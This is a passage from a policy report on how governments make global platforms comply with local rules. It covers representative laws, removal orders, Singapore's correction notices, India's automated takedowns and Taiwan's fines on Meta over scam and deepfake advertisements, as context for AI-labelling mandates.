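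In July 2023 BTK again banned advertising on Twitter because the company had no representative, and a deputy minister said a bandwidth limit would follow within three months, according to Duvar English's *Turkish authorities ban advertising on Twitter*. İFÖD now lists X, formerly Twitter, among the platforms that have appointed a representative. It also reports that Turkey has never limited a platform's bandwidth for lacking one, so the threat alone seems to have been enough.

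Platforms that had appointed a representative were still slowed down for other reasons. OONI's *Throttling of Social Media in Türkiye During Protests* used network measurements to examine restrictions in March and September 2025, both during political unrest. Users reported trouble reaching X, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, all of which had complied with the law years before.

### What the Turkish offices changed

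Platforms were more willing to comply with removal orders after they appointed local representatives. In 2024 TikTok complied with 91.8% of the Turkish government's removal requests, according to *Social Media Companies Should Resist Turkish State Censorship*, an appeal to the platforms. X complied with 85.66% in the second half of that year, when only one other country sent it more requests. Meta refused some Turkish requests and paid a "substantial" fine for doing so, according to a Politico report cited in ARTICLE 19's *Joint Open Letter to SMPs*.

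It is hard to say how much of this compliance the representatives caused. In 2022 parliament raised the penalties for ignoring removal and blocking orders, which would have increased compliance by itself. Bluesky, a smaller network that İFÖD does not name among the platforms with a Turkish representative, restricted 13 accounts and one post in Turkey after 17 April 2025. If it had no representative there, an order sent from Turkey was enough. A representative makes orders quicker to deliver and penalties easier to apply, but the penalties give the company its reason to obey.

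The law was also supposed to make platforms more accountable to Turkish users, but Yaman Akdeniz and Ozan Güven found little progress on this in their study for İFÖD. According to Bianet's *Social media platforms turn to censorship to protect commercial interests*, the platforms set up companies, increased their capital and published the reports that the law required. Akdeniz and Güven conclude that the reports did not let the public follow what was being removed, and that the platforms had become part of a "digital obedience regime".

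Turkish officials have representatives who act on their orders, and Turkish users learn little about it. Korean officials have a growing list of names and addresses, but with less practical effect. Companies' behaviour in each country depended more on the penalties behind the duty to appoint a representative than on how that duty was worded.

### Registration in Indonesia, Vietnam and Malaysia

Indonesia's rule dates from 2020 and applies to almost any online service, including search engines, games and payment companies. Foreign services must register with the communications ministry, which can block those that do not. Registered services must remove prohibited content within 24 hours of an order, or four hours in urgent cases, and give the authorities access to data on request.

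The Indonesian ministry set a registration deadline of 20 July 2022. Google, Meta, Netflix and Twitter registered around that date after months of delay. On 30 July the ministry blocked several services that had not registered, including PayPal, Yahoo and the game store Steam. Most registered and were back within about a week. PayPal returned sooner because the ministry reopened it temporarily so that Indonesian freelancers could withdraw their earnings.

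Registration got companies onto a list quickly and cheaply, but had less effect on how they handled content. It gave Indonesia's communications ministry somewhere to send its orders, and two years later the ministry was still trying to get companies to obey them. In May 2024 the minister threatened Google, Meta, TikTok, X and Telegram with fines of up to 500 million rupiah (about $31,000) for each piece of online gambling content they failed to remove.

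Vietnam's Decree 147 took effect on 25 December 2024. It requires foreign platforms with at least 100,000 visits a month from Vietnam to notify the government of their contact details, a lighter duty than opening an office. Platforms also have heavier duties under the decree, as they must tie accounts to a verified phone number or identity number before users can post, and must take down unlawful content within 24 hours of a request.

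Vietnam's registration decree mostly gave legal form to an arrangement that already existed with the largest platforms. Vietnamese officials had claimed for years that Facebook and Google acted on more than 90% of their requests. These rates are the state's own counts and don't measure whether the requests were justified. In 2020, Facebook agreed to restrict more political posts after state telecom companies slowed its traffic for about seven weeks. Telegram had not joined the arrangement, and in May 2025 the government ordered telecom operators to block it.

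Since 1 January 2025, Malaysia has required a licence for any social media or messaging service with at least 8 million users in the country. Running a service without one can bring a fine of up to 500,000 ringgit (more than $100,000) and up to five years in prison. TikTok and the Chinese messaging app WeChat had licences on the first day. Telegram was close to obtaining one, and Meta had begun the process. Google questioned whether the rule fitted YouTube, and X said it had fewer than 8 million Malaysian users.

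Malaysia changed its law instead of prosecuting the companies that had not applied for a licence. From 1 January 2026, any service above the threshold counts as licensed whether or not it has applied. A company can no longer legally stay outside the system by not applying, but the change did not make anyone in Kuala Lumpur responsible for replying to the regulator.

A real licence had not guaranteed compliance either. In June 2025 the regulator took Telegram, by then a licence holder, to court, alleging that it had failed to remove content from two channels. The licence did make the case simpler to bring, because Telegram had accepted the duties that came with it.

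Nepal also demanded that platforms register, in 2025, with consequences that were mainly about blocking.

### Staff as hostages

The main objection to all these laws is that they put people where a government can threaten them. EFF warned that Turkish representatives could face retaliation if their company refused a disproportionate order. When Facebook and YouTube agreed to appoint representatives, Amnesty International's Turkey campaigner, Milena Buyum, wrote that the companies were "in serious danger of becoming an instrument of state censorship", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Turkey slaps ad ban on Twitter under new social media law*.

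A platform's local employees can face arrest or prosecution even if they are not its formal representatives. In March 2016 Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice-president, because WhatsApp had not handed over messages in a drug case. Facebook owned WhatsApp, but Dzodan did not run it, and WhatsApp said it had no copy of the messages. A court released him the next day. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after officials threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office and said that a Supreme Court judge had threatened its legal representative with arrest.

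The Russian case shows most clearly why governments find local office requirements useful. A company can absorb a fine, but it is much harder for it to let an employee go to prison over an app. Governments can use the threat of prison to enforce unlawful orders as easily as lawful ones, without a court or any public record. A labelling law that requires a local office would therefore also give future governments a way to make such threats.

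Governments reply that they cannot enforce a duty if they have no one to serve with an order. When Telegram ignored Brazil's electoral court, the only measure left was to block the whole app. With a local representative, Brazil could have taken a smaller step. Governments with a record of censorship are not the only ones to require a representative. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services without an establishment in the EU to appoint a legal representative there, and the AI Act requires the same of providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models based outside the EU. The EU also lets authorities hold a platform's representative liable alongside the company.

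Both sides have a point, and they disagree largely about whether a state needs someone it can arrest to enforce its rules. Turkey's experience suggests it does not. Pressure on their income from Turkish advertisers led the platforms to concede while they were still refusing to name representatives, and later to appoint them. A state that can withhold enough advertising can therefore enforce an appointment, and perhaps a labelling duty, without threatening any individual. A state with little advertising to withhold may be more tempted to threaten staff.

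A law can lower the risk by making the company alone liable for what the representative does, limiting the role to receiving and answering official documents, and letting a company appoint a law firm that has no control over its content. South Korea's AI Basic Act comes fairly close to this. According to Son, Anthropic named its Korean subsidiary, Anthropic Korea LLC, as its representative and designated a legal executive at its headquarters as the responsible person. Korean police could not easily arrest that executive.

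These protections also make it easier for a company to appoint a representative who can do very little. A law firm is hard to threaten partly because it has no power over the product, but for the same reason a complaint to it may achieve nothing. The nine companies that shared an address in 2021 had used the same freedom to choose. Korea's later privacy rules, however, force a company to name its own subsidiary. This makes the representative more useful to a person with a complaint, but it also puts employees who could previously avoid the role into the position that EFF and Amnesty worry about.

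## Orders to remove, restrict or correct a post

States send orders to platforms directly or through a local representative. Most orders ask the platform to delete or hide a post. Singapore can also order a platform to leave a post up and attach a notice to it, which is the closest precedent for a mandatory AI label. Platforms have published figures on government orders for more than a decade, but the figures are easy to misread.

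### From the notice to the decision

If the finance minister clip appears on Facebook and a regulator in the minister's country wants it removed, the regulator sends Meta a notice that identifies the post and the law it allegedly breaks. Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* sets out the steps that follow.

1. Staff check the post against Facebook's own rules, the Community Standards. If it breaks them, Meta usually deletes it worldwide and the process ends.
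2. If it does not, lawyers check whether the request is valid and whether the post breaks local law. They can reject the request at this point.
3. If they let it through, staff carry out a human-rights assessment.
4. Meta then either refuses or hides the post from users in that country, a step called geo-restriction. It tells the authority what it did and, if it hid the post, tells the person who posted it.

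TikTok also checks a post against its own rules and then against local law before it hides the post in that country or rejects the request.

Meta's human-rights assessment has five parts. Four follow human-rights law: whether the national law is clear and fair enough, whether the order has a legitimate aim, whether the restriction is necessary in a democracy, and whether a narrower step would do. The fifth, "external risks", includes the blocking or slowing of Meta's services, penalties and the arrest of employees. A weak legal claim can therefore get further if the state making it can credibly threaten such measures.

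Meta's *Case studies* describes two cases from August 2026 with different outcomes. Vietnam's public security ministry asked Meta to hide 100 Facebook pages and profiles linked to overseas political groups and activists, and Meta understood that refusing could lead to restrictions on its services. None of the pages or profiles broke Meta's rules. Meta temporarily hid 23 of them in Vietnam and took no action on the other 77. Saudi Arabia's regulator asked for action on 183 accounts and pages, some of them run by media and civil society organisations. Meta deleted 92 under its own rules and hid the other 91 in Saudi Arabia.

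The Vietnamese ministry also asked Meta that month to change the algorithms of Threads, its text-based app, so that people would see less about a traffic incident from 2025. Meta left the posts in feeds and search but took the subject off the app's list of trending topics in Vietnam, saying it did so to keep Threads available there. A visible AI label is also a change to what an app displays, so this case suggests that a smaller state can sometimes obtain such a change for its own territory.

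Several platforms already ask uploaders to declare realistic AI content, so a regulator's notice about an unlabelled deepfake could succeed at the first check, against the platform's own rules, even in a country with no labelling law. A national law would matter when it requires more than those rules.

If the finance minister clip runs as an advertisement and Meta acts on it, Meta removes it worldwide under its advertising policies and does not count it in its published figures. For ordinary posts, the company "strongly" opposes legal demands for worldwide removal, according to Meta's *Global restrictions*.

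### What the platforms' reports show

Platforms count both requests and items. Maynard explains in *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google* that a request is what a government submits, and an item is one post, account or web address named in it. One request can name thousands of items. In the table, "acted on" means the platform either removed the item under its own rules or hid it under local law.

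| State | Platform and period | What the state sent | What the platform did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | TikTok, January–June 2024 | 2,606 requests naming 8,836 items | Acted on 85% of items |
| Turkey | TikTok, July–December 2024 | 253 requests naming 1,392 items | Acted on 94% of items |
| Bangladesh | TikTok, April–June 2025 | 111 requests naming 1,319 items | Acted on at least 91% of items |
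| Kenya | Google, January–June 2025 | More requests than in earlier periods | Refused about 62% of requests |
| South Korea | Automattic, January–June 2025 | 24 requests naming 3,510 sites | Acted on 100% of requests |
| Vietnam | Meta, July–December 2025 | Meta gives no total | Hid more than 5,300 items |
| Indonesia | Meta, January–June 2026 | Meta gives no total | Hid 20.6 million items |

The Malaysian row comes from World of Buzz, a Malaysian news site, and the Turkish one from *TikTok*, another part of the study by the Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD). The Bangladeshi figures are in Digi Bangla Tech's *TikTok Tightens Tolerance* (2025). Automattic, which runs the blogging services WordPress.com and Tumblr, published the Korean row. The Kenyan figure is the weakest because it comes from a blog post, Trendpulsenew's *Google Refuses Majority of Kenyan Government Content Takedown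 Requests* (2026). Meta's *Vietnam* gives the Vietnamese total, and the Indonesian one comes from a Reuters explainer, Vengattil and Kalra's *What is Modi’s automated takedown law* (2026).

Malaysia's requests to TikTok had almost doubled by the first half of 2025, to 5,141, the most from any of the 89 countries that sent one. Romania, whose presidential election was annulled the previous December amid concern about foreign influence on TikTok, came second with about 3,432, according to Tech Economy's *Every Hour in the First Half of 2025, Roughly 1,700 Videos* (2026). Few governments have more power to give platforms orders than Singapore's, but it sent TikTok only 47 requests in the whole of 2023, according to The Vibes.

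Meta's worldwide report counts only the content the company hid, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate from it. More data is public about Turkey. Harici, a Turkish news site, reports that Meta received 5,677 removal requests from Turkish authorities in 2024, 4,199 of them from the internet regulator, BTK. Instagram complied with about 80% of Turkish removal requests that year, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Tech giants help Ankara censor online speech on a massive scale*.

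X is the hardest of the four to track because it has published few worldwide reports since 2021, although it still produces the detailed ones the EU requires. When Turkey ordered it to suspend hundreds of accounts during the protests of spring 2025, X mostly complied while challenging the demands in court, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey fines Meta for refusing to suspend protest-linked accounts*. Most of the accounts belonged to university-linked activists, and X suspended them only in Turkey.

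Google refused 25% of Kenyan requests in the first half of 2024, 46% in the second half and 62% in the first half of 2025, while the number of requests rose. Google may have become stricter, or Kenya may have started making requests that Google was always likely to refuse.

### The rates that governments announce

Governments publish compliance rates as well, and these are usually high. On 2 March 2026 Malaysia's communications ministry reported that platforms had complied with around 90% of the 115,161 requests it sent in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communications issued report on social media platforms' compliance*. This rate is close to the 85% on TikTok two years earlier, but the ministry's figures are much harder to compare with Meta's. Meta's *Malaysia* records just over 13,000 items hidden at the communications regulator's request in the first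 half of 2025, mainly for gambling, hate speech and fraud. The ministry's count covers several platforms and probably includes posts that broke the platforms' own rules, which Meta leaves out.

Malaysia was not satisfied with a 90% compliance rate. In May 2026 its regulator served TikTok with a legal notice over offensive content about the country's king, Fortune (2026) reported. The regulator said TikTok had not removed the material promptly or stopped it from spreading. Deleting a post counts as compliance even if a million people have already watched it.

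Vietnamese officials claim that Facebook and Google act on more than 90% of the government's requests, but Meta hid only 23 of the 100 pages in August. Both figures could be accurate. The officials' rate covers all their requests, many of which may concern scams or fake accounts that Meta would delete anyway. The 100 pages were mostly the work of known opponents of the government, and Meta had most reason to resist requests to hide those.

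Meta's count of hidden posts is more informative about Vietnam than either rate. Meta hid 982 posts there in the first half of 2022 and more than 3,200 items in the period covered by Radio Free Asia's *Facebook blocks post on alleged sex assault by Vietnamese officials* (2024), the fifth increase in a row. In the second half of 2025 it hid more than 5,300, most of them for allegedly distorting facts or insulting organisations or individuals. According to Legal Initiatives for Vietnam (2024), a human-rights group, the government and some of the companies acknowledge that much of the restricted content criticises the government. Officials announced rates above 90% for much of this time, but those rates did not show the fivefold rise in what Meta withheld from Vietnamese users.

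### The same rate, two kinds of influence

TikTok's figures for the second half of 2023 allow a direct comparison of Malaysia and Turkey. TechTRP, a Malaysian technology site, reported the Malaysian figures, and İFÖD's study includes the Turkish ones.

| July–December 2023 | Malaysia | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Items the state named | 6,231 | 616 |
| Removed under TikTok's own rules | 2,514 | 349 |
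| Acted on under local law | 2,970 | 194 |
| Left alone | 747 | 73 |
| Share acted on | 88% | 88% |

The local-law row shows a state's influence most clearly, because TikTok would otherwise have left those posts up. Malaysia got TikTok to act on 2,970 of them, 15 times as many as Turkey, although Turkey has more than twice Malaysia's population. The comparison is limited because TikTok did not describe what Malaysia had asked it to restrict. If Malaysia's posts were mostly gambling promotions and Turkey's mostly journalism, the smaller number would matter more. Turkey's figure was also unusually low. In the previous six months, when Turkey held a general election, TikTok acted on 3,796 items there under local law.

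İFÖD lists a removal rate of 81% for Turkey in this period, but its item counts give 88%, presumably because TikTok calculates its published rate differently. In Malaysia, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching took the gap between 1,862 requests and 6,231 items to mean that not all the requests came from the government. More likely, the 1,862 requests named 6,231 items in total.

Removals under a platform's own rules cause a bigger problem. In the first half of 2022 TikTok attributed one of its 77 actions on Turkish requests to a breach of its own guidelines. In the second half of 2024 it attributed 883 of 1,302 to such breaches. The Freedom of Expression Association's *The Illusion of Transparency and the Digital Obedience Regime* uses the term "laundering censorship" for this kind of recording, because a platform can delete a post at a state's request and record the removal as routine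 moderation. The increase could also have happened because Turkish police began reporting more scams and other ordinary rule-breaking. Nobody outside TikTok can tell which explanation is right without seeing the posts.

Google's totals also include court orders that were never directed at it and government requests to check content against Google's policies. The removal rate on Maynard's dashboard includes items that had disappeared before Google acted. According to Google's *What is a content removal request?*, a single web address can relate to thousands of advertisements.

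A high compliance rate can also mean that a state asks only for what it knows it will get. South Korea's rate at Automattic was 100%, but every successful request concerned content that broke the company's own policies, so Automattic removed nothing solely because Korea had demanded it. Vietnam's 23% on its list of 100 pages shows more influence, since Meta would otherwise have left all of them up. States also ask for different things. Between 2011 and 2021, countries with low freedom scores sent Google more requests than freer countries did. They more often cited national security or criticism of the government and less often cited defamation.

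The most serious gap in compliance rates, for labelling, is that they count only the posts a state has noticed. If Malaysia finds ten unlabelled deepfakes and TikTok acts on nine, the compliance rate is 90%, even if ten thousand others are circulating. Officials might accept that for a ban on insulting the king, but a labelling mandate covers every AI-made post in its scope, most of which no official will ever see.

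### Singapore's correction notices

Singapore passed the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, known as POFMA, in May 2019. The Act lets any government minister order a correction if somebody has published a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister thinks a correction is in the public interest. The minister instructs the POFMA Office, which issues the order. There are several kinds:

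- a correction direction requires the person who made the statement to publish a notice with it;
- a targeted correction direction requires the platform to show the notice to people in Singapore who see the post;
- a general correction direction requires a platform to show a correction to users in Singapore more widely, whether or not they saw the original claim;
- a disabling direction requires the platform to hide the post from users in Singapore.

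The first test with a foreign platform came in November 2019. The States Times Review, a Facebook page that the government critic Alex Tan ran from Australia, had made claims about an arrest and an election. Tan refused to publish a correction, and Singapore's police had no practical way to make him. The government turned to Facebook, which attached a notice the next day. Facebook wrote that it was "legally required to tell you" that the government considered the post false. Only users in Singapore saw the notice, and the post stayed up.

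Tan continued to ignore orders, and in February 2020 the communications ministry told Facebook to block the whole page in Singapore. Facebook complied, but called such orders "disproportionate" and said they contradicted the government's assurances that it would not use POFMA for censorship, according to The Verge Today. In May the ministry acted against two more of Tan's pages, and Facebook concluded that it was "legally compelled to restrict access" to them, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Facebook complies with MCI's page restriction request, makes concerns known*.

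Ministers have used the law dozens of times since. In May 2021, Facebook and Twitter had to show users in Singapore a correction to claims about a "Singapore variant" of the coronavirus. On 5 November 2024, the home affairs ministry sought targeted correction directions against Meta after people reposted claims by the Transformative Justice Collective, a group that campaigns against the death penalty. Meta had to alert users who had seen the posts and link to the government's clarification, according to Digital Policy Alert. In September 2025, Meta and X received targeted directions after non-compliance with the law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development and Information instructed POFMA Office*. No large platform appears to have refused to show a correction.

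Several features of the law made compliance easy. Singapore's officials find the post, decide that it is false and write the correction notice, so the platform doesn't have to detect or judge anything. The platform can attribute the finding to the government without endorsing it, as Facebook did. The notice appears only in Singapore and the post stays up, which probably explains why Facebook protested most sharply against the order to hide Tan's page. Officials in Singapore can also easily verify compliance by opening the post.

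A platform that ignores a correction direction faces a fine of up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 a day while the breach continues, and the government can ultimately have its service blocked. Meta, Google and TikTok also run large regional offices in Singapore, so the state has staff and assets within reach. A country that copied the statute without hosting such offices would have less leverage. How much less is hard to judge, because Facebook complied from the start and Singapore never had to act against a large platform that refused.

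POFMA could be adapted to AI labels with fairly few changes. If the finance minister clip appeared in Singapore, the government could already order a correction, because the announcement it shows is false. An AI labelling version would let a regulator order a platform to label a specific post as AI-generated even if the post made no false claim. The platform would keep most of the features that made corrections tolerable.

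It would also inherit the law's weaknesses. Finding each post and preparing an order takes time. In the Transformative Justice Collective case, the reposts dated from 23 and 24 October, and the order came 12 days after the later ones. Alerting people who have already seen a post repairs some of the damage, but a clip about frozen bank withdrawals could start a bank run in an afternoon.

The government would also decide what counts as AI-generated. The finance minister knows whether the announcement happened, but it is much harder to establish whether a clip of soldiers beating a protester is synthetic, and the officials deciding might have reason to discredit a genuine recording. POFMA requires compliance during an appeal, which goes to the minister before it can reach a court. A labelling law with the same procedure would let a government discredit real footage for days before a judge reviewed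 the case.

Platforms have responded differently to POFMA's general duties than to orders about single posts. The law's codes of practice require greater transparency in political advertising, according to MDDI, Singapore's digital development ministry. Google responded to that code in late 2019 by refusing to carry political advertisements in Singapore. A platform can comply with an order about one post by adding a few lines of text, but a standing duty requires it to classify everything it carries and accept liability for mistakes. General AI labelling mandates are standing duties, so Facebook's quick compliance over Tan's post is a poor guide to how platforms would respond to one.

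Even Singapore does not rely only on corrections. On 8 March 2026 its police issued Meta five disabling directions under a separate law on online crime, ordering it to hide posts containing a video of a man stepping on a Quran, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore Police Force issued disabling directions to Meta*. A correction would have been little use because the video was apparently genuine and the authorities objected to the act itself.

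### India's automated takedowns

In February 2026 India changed its internet rules, in the same package that introduced AI labelling duties. Platforms must now remove content within three hours of an authority declaring it unlawful, down from 36. The largest platforms must also use technical measures such as "automated tools" to find and remove "exactly identical" content, so the state does not have to name every post. A platform that fails to comply risks losing its legal protection from liability for what users post.

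Meta hid 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months, according to Vengattil and Kalra. Meta attributes the rise to automated detection of identical copies and denies that the authorities sent more requests. Google, which does not disclose whether it uses such tools, received requests covering more than 65,000 items in the same period, its highest total for India.

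A single order can now remove a post and every copy of it, and the people who posted the copies may learn little about why. India is one of seven places where Meta does not tell users which authority asked for a restriction. *Blocked, never told why* (Surya and Usmani) reports on users affected by the takedowns. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) recounts that the Instagram account of the Cockroach Janata Party, a satirical movement with 24.8 million followers, became temporarily unavailable in India after a protest on 20 July, and that the movement's founder blamed the prime minister.

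On 25 November an official of the youth wing of Congress, the main opposition party, asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the automated-removal rule. The petition names two ministries and Meta, and calls Meta's systems "an instrument for the suppression of lawful political expression" (Sinha, 2026, *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*). It alleges that the tools catch far more than identical copies. It cites hidden posts including a birthday greeting between party workers and a wedding invitation handed to the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi, and argues that they share only Gandhi's name or photograph. Meta told the party in a private meeting that it is politically neutral and is following Indian law. The rule requires human oversight of the tools, so if the allegation is right, either Meta's checks failed or the orders were broader than the rule allows.

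Indonesia has more automated restrictions than any other country, including India, which is Meta's largest market with more than 500 million users. Meta hid 20.6 million items in Indonesia in the first half of 2026, over 20 million of them for alleged breaches of gambling law. India and Indonesia together accounted for about 96% of everything Meta hid in particular countries. South Korea has a narrower system, in which Meta automatically hides files that match digital fingerprints sent by the media regulator, according to Meta's *South Korea*. Many of these restrictions fall under the law that covers illegally filmed sexual content. Meta describes automatic restriction as uncommon and says it does this only when the law obliges it to. Indonesia's example suggests that a country can secure automatic restrictions even if it provides only a small share of advertising revenue.

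Automated matching could make Singapore's model work at a larger scale. Officials would identify one deepfake, and the platform would add the AI label to every copy in the country, including later uploads. Meta already does something technically similar in India, and the method would cover reposts whose provenance data a platform had stripped. But matching needs a known file to start from, so it would miss any clip nobody had reported.

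The state would also have to decide how close a match must be. Exact matching fails once somebody crops the video or films it from another screen, but looser matching risks catching unrelated posts, as the Congress party alleges has happened in India. A state could reasonably accept looser matching for labels than for removals, because people can still watch a wrongly labelled video and argue about it.

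## Fines, courts and pressure from the United States

Most AI labelling laws rely on fines, which are only as effective as the state's means of collecting them. Turkey's fines on social networks worked mainly as a warning of the advertising ban that followed. South Korea's largest fine under its AI law equals a few seconds of Meta's revenue. But most global platforms are American, and the US government has begun to treat fines large enough to worry them as a trade dispute.

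### From a breach to a payment

A regulator first has to make a finding against a particular company. For the finance minister clip, it would have to show that the clip is synthetic, that the law required a label and that the platform, not the uploader, had to add it. It also has to address the right legal entity, which companies can dispute in court. In October 2023 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, fined X A$610,500 for failing to answer questions about child abuse material. X argued that the questions had gone to Twitter Inc., which had since merged into X Corp and no longer existed. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024, and appeal judges rejected it in July 2025, 21 months after the fine.

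An appeal often postpones payment, so a company may gain from one even if it expects to lose. After the appeal, the regulator has to collect the fine, which can be quick if the company keeps money in the country. In December 2021 a Moscow court fined Google 7.2 billion roubles (about $98 million) over content it had not deleted. Bailiffs seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy the next year. Russian courts kept adding penalties in a separate dispute over YouTube channels. By October 2024 these had reached about two undecillion roubles (a 2 followed by 36 zeros), and Google had no assets left in Russia to pay them.

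Brazil collected fines from X partly by taking money from a related company. X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 while it owed fines there, and a Supreme Court judge froze the local accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet business that Elon Musk also controls. In September the court took 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) from the two companies' accounts. Starlink objected that it was a separate company and had broken no order. Few platforms have a sister company with customers and cash in the country, so most states could not copy this.

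If the platform has no local assets, American courts are little help in collecting a fine, because the model law that most US states have adopted on recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines and penalties. A country could instead order local advertisers to pay the treasury what they owe the platform. This would resemble Turkey's advertising ban, but it would raise little from a platform that charges its customers' cards automatically.

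A local subsidiary does not always solve the problem either. It is legally a separate company, and often it only markets advertising while customers sign contracts with a firm abroad. Unless the law makes it liable for its parent's fines, it can truthfully say that it does not run the service.

### Taiwan's rule for advertisements

Taiwan has probably come closest of any smaller state to enforcing an AI labelling rule against a global platform. The rule covers only advertisements, and the government wrote it to fight fraud, including investment scams that use well-known people's faces. The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act came into force on 31 July 2024, according to *Taiwan*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie. In September the Ministry of Digital Affairs listed the advertising platforms run by Google, Meta, TikTok and LY Corporation, which owns the messaging app LINE, as large enough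 to fall under the Act. A foreign operator with no office in Taiwan must name a legal representative there.

Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by a Taiwanese law firm, sets out what the platforms must do:

- mark each advertisement as one, and name who placed it and who paid for it;
- require advertisers to say whether the advertisement shows a personal likeness that AI or deepfake technology generated, and state this clearly in the advertisement;
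- remove or block a suspected scam within 24 hours of a notice from the police or another authority.

If space is short, the platform can put everything except the word "advertisement" behind a link. On a phone, this could leave the AI disclosure where few people would look.

The ordinary fines run from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about $7,000 to $345,000), and the ministry can repeat them until the platform corrects the fault. For serious or persistent breaches, it can also slow the platform's traffic or cut off access. A platform that breaks its duties on suspected scams may have to compensate people who believed the advertisement, jointly with whoever placed it, and victims can seek this compensation themselves.

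An advertisement is easier to police than an ordinary post because the platform has a paying customer and can review the material before anyone sees it. The platform can easily add a question about AI to the order form. If it asks the same question of someone uploading a video for friends, the answer isn't covered by a contract.

Taiwan was slow to use its powers. In spring 2025 the Criminal Investigation Bureau revealed that the ministry had not penalised Meta, although Facebook had removed more than 38,000 scam ads in the first quarter, Taiwan News reported. A deputy minister replied that the interior ministry had not yet sent a report. Police described an "endless loop" in which they searched for scams and Facebook removed only what they reported.

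The fines began soon afterwards.

| Date | Fine on Meta | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | NT$1 million (about $33,000) | Two advertisements without the required details of who placed and paid for them |
| 30 June 2025 | NT$15 million (about $510,000) | 23 cases of the same kind |
| 21 August 2025 | NT$2.5 million (about $82,000) | Failure to remove scam advertisements within 24 hours |
| August 2026 | NT$5 million (roughly $165,000) | Disclosure of AI-generated or deepfake likenesses in advertisements |
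| August 2026 | NT$5 million (roughly $165,000) | Handling of scam advertisements |

The first fine was for missing names. When Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced it, officials recalled that the platforms had said, while the ministry was drafting the rules, that they were willing to comply. The second fine was 15 times as large, according to Focus Taiwan (2025). The ministry concluded that Facebook had "a major systematic oversight" in how it managed advertisements, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

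The third fine began with removal notices from Taipei's city government. Between 18 June and 14 July 2025 the city notified Meta of 1,763 infractions, and in 77 of them Meta failed to remove false advertisements in time, the Taipei Times reported. Meta blamed the government's paper notices for the delays, according to TVBS News, which put the three fines at NT$18.5 million in total. Meta had a point, because a posted notice could take longer to arrive than the 24-hour deadline allowed. The city had been sending official letters on paper every day or two since May, as the Ministry of Digital Affairs acknowledged in *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*. The ministry has since built an online reporting system and asked local governments to send notices electronically.

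None of the 2025 fines concerned AI. The first clear case came in August 2026, when the ministry issued two fines on one day, one of them for breaching the rule on AI and deepfake likenesses, according to *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*, a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99% of reported web addresses within 24 hours. It also said that it puts an "AI info" label on advertisements made or heavily edited with its own AI tools, and on those in which it detects industry-standard signals from other companies' tools.

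A scammer can avoid both triggers by using an open-weight model or stripping out the signal. Advertisers are supposed to declare the likeness, but a scammer is unlikely to do so. Taiwan's rule should therefore work fairly well on honest advertisers and badly on the criminals it was aimed at, unless fines push Meta to look for deepfakes that carry no signal.

### What the Taiwanese fines changed

Taiwan's five fines against Meta total NT$28.5 million, less than three minutes of the company's 2025 revenue. The fines are better documented than the amount Meta paid.

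Meta has become more active against scam advertisements in Taiwan, although it is hard to say how much the fines contributed. It removed 10.9 million of them on its own initiative between March 2024 and mid-July 2026 (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2026). More than 3.1 million of these removals came between January and mid-July 2026, when Meta also applied stricter checks to high-risk advertisers, the news site ETtoday reported (蘇, 2026). Meta therefore removed about 480,000 a month in 2026, up from about 350,000 a month before. Either better detection or more scams could explain the rise, and Meta was already removing scam advertisements in large numbers before the Act existed.

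Opposition legislators think the fines are far too low. At a press conference on 24 September 2026, Kuomintang members calculated that the fines averaged NT$31,000 a case, according to 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. The third fine was close to that average, at NT$2.5 million for 77 late removals, or about NT$32,000 each. In May 2025 the ministry charged NT$500,000 an advertisement, and at that rate the 77 would have cost Meta NT$38.5 million. The government's fraud dashboard showed losses of NT$164.3 billion over two years, presumably from fraud of every kind.

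The legislators also accused Meta of hiding behind a subsidiary. One of them, Lai Shyh-bao, wants the law to require platforms to open a branch in Taiwan that shares liability. A branch is part of the foreign company, so its debts are the company's debts. The change would close the gap left by a separate subsidiary, but Taiwan would still have to set fines high enough to make collection worthwhile.

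Labelling of ordinary posts is still under negotiation. The ministry has been meeting Meta, Google and LINE since early 2026 about visible labels on AI-generated images, and it plans three mechanisms, according to Newtalk's *數發部擬推3機制 促Meta等平台落實AI生成影像標示* (2026). Uploaders would declare AI content, platforms would scan files for hidden markings and add missing labels, and a complaints channel would cover anything both had missed. Officials want labels that people will notice, but are not asking for a standard size or position. They objected that YouTube put its notice in the video description, where viewers had to click to see it, and asked for a label below the video.

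In October the ministry said Google was moving faster than Meta, which was still making technical changes. LINE will start with advertisements and other public content, because labelling private chats would intrude on users' privacy. Taiwan can cut off access under its fraud law, which may encourage platforms to cooperate, but that law gives the ministry no general power to punish unlabelled posts.

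In August 2026 Poland asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250 million over scam advertisements, after giving the company seven days to answer nine questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Poland has asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250M*). The sum is more than 300 times the total of Taiwan's five fines, but Poland has to persuade the Commission to impose it.

### Nigeria and a fine large enough to negotiate over

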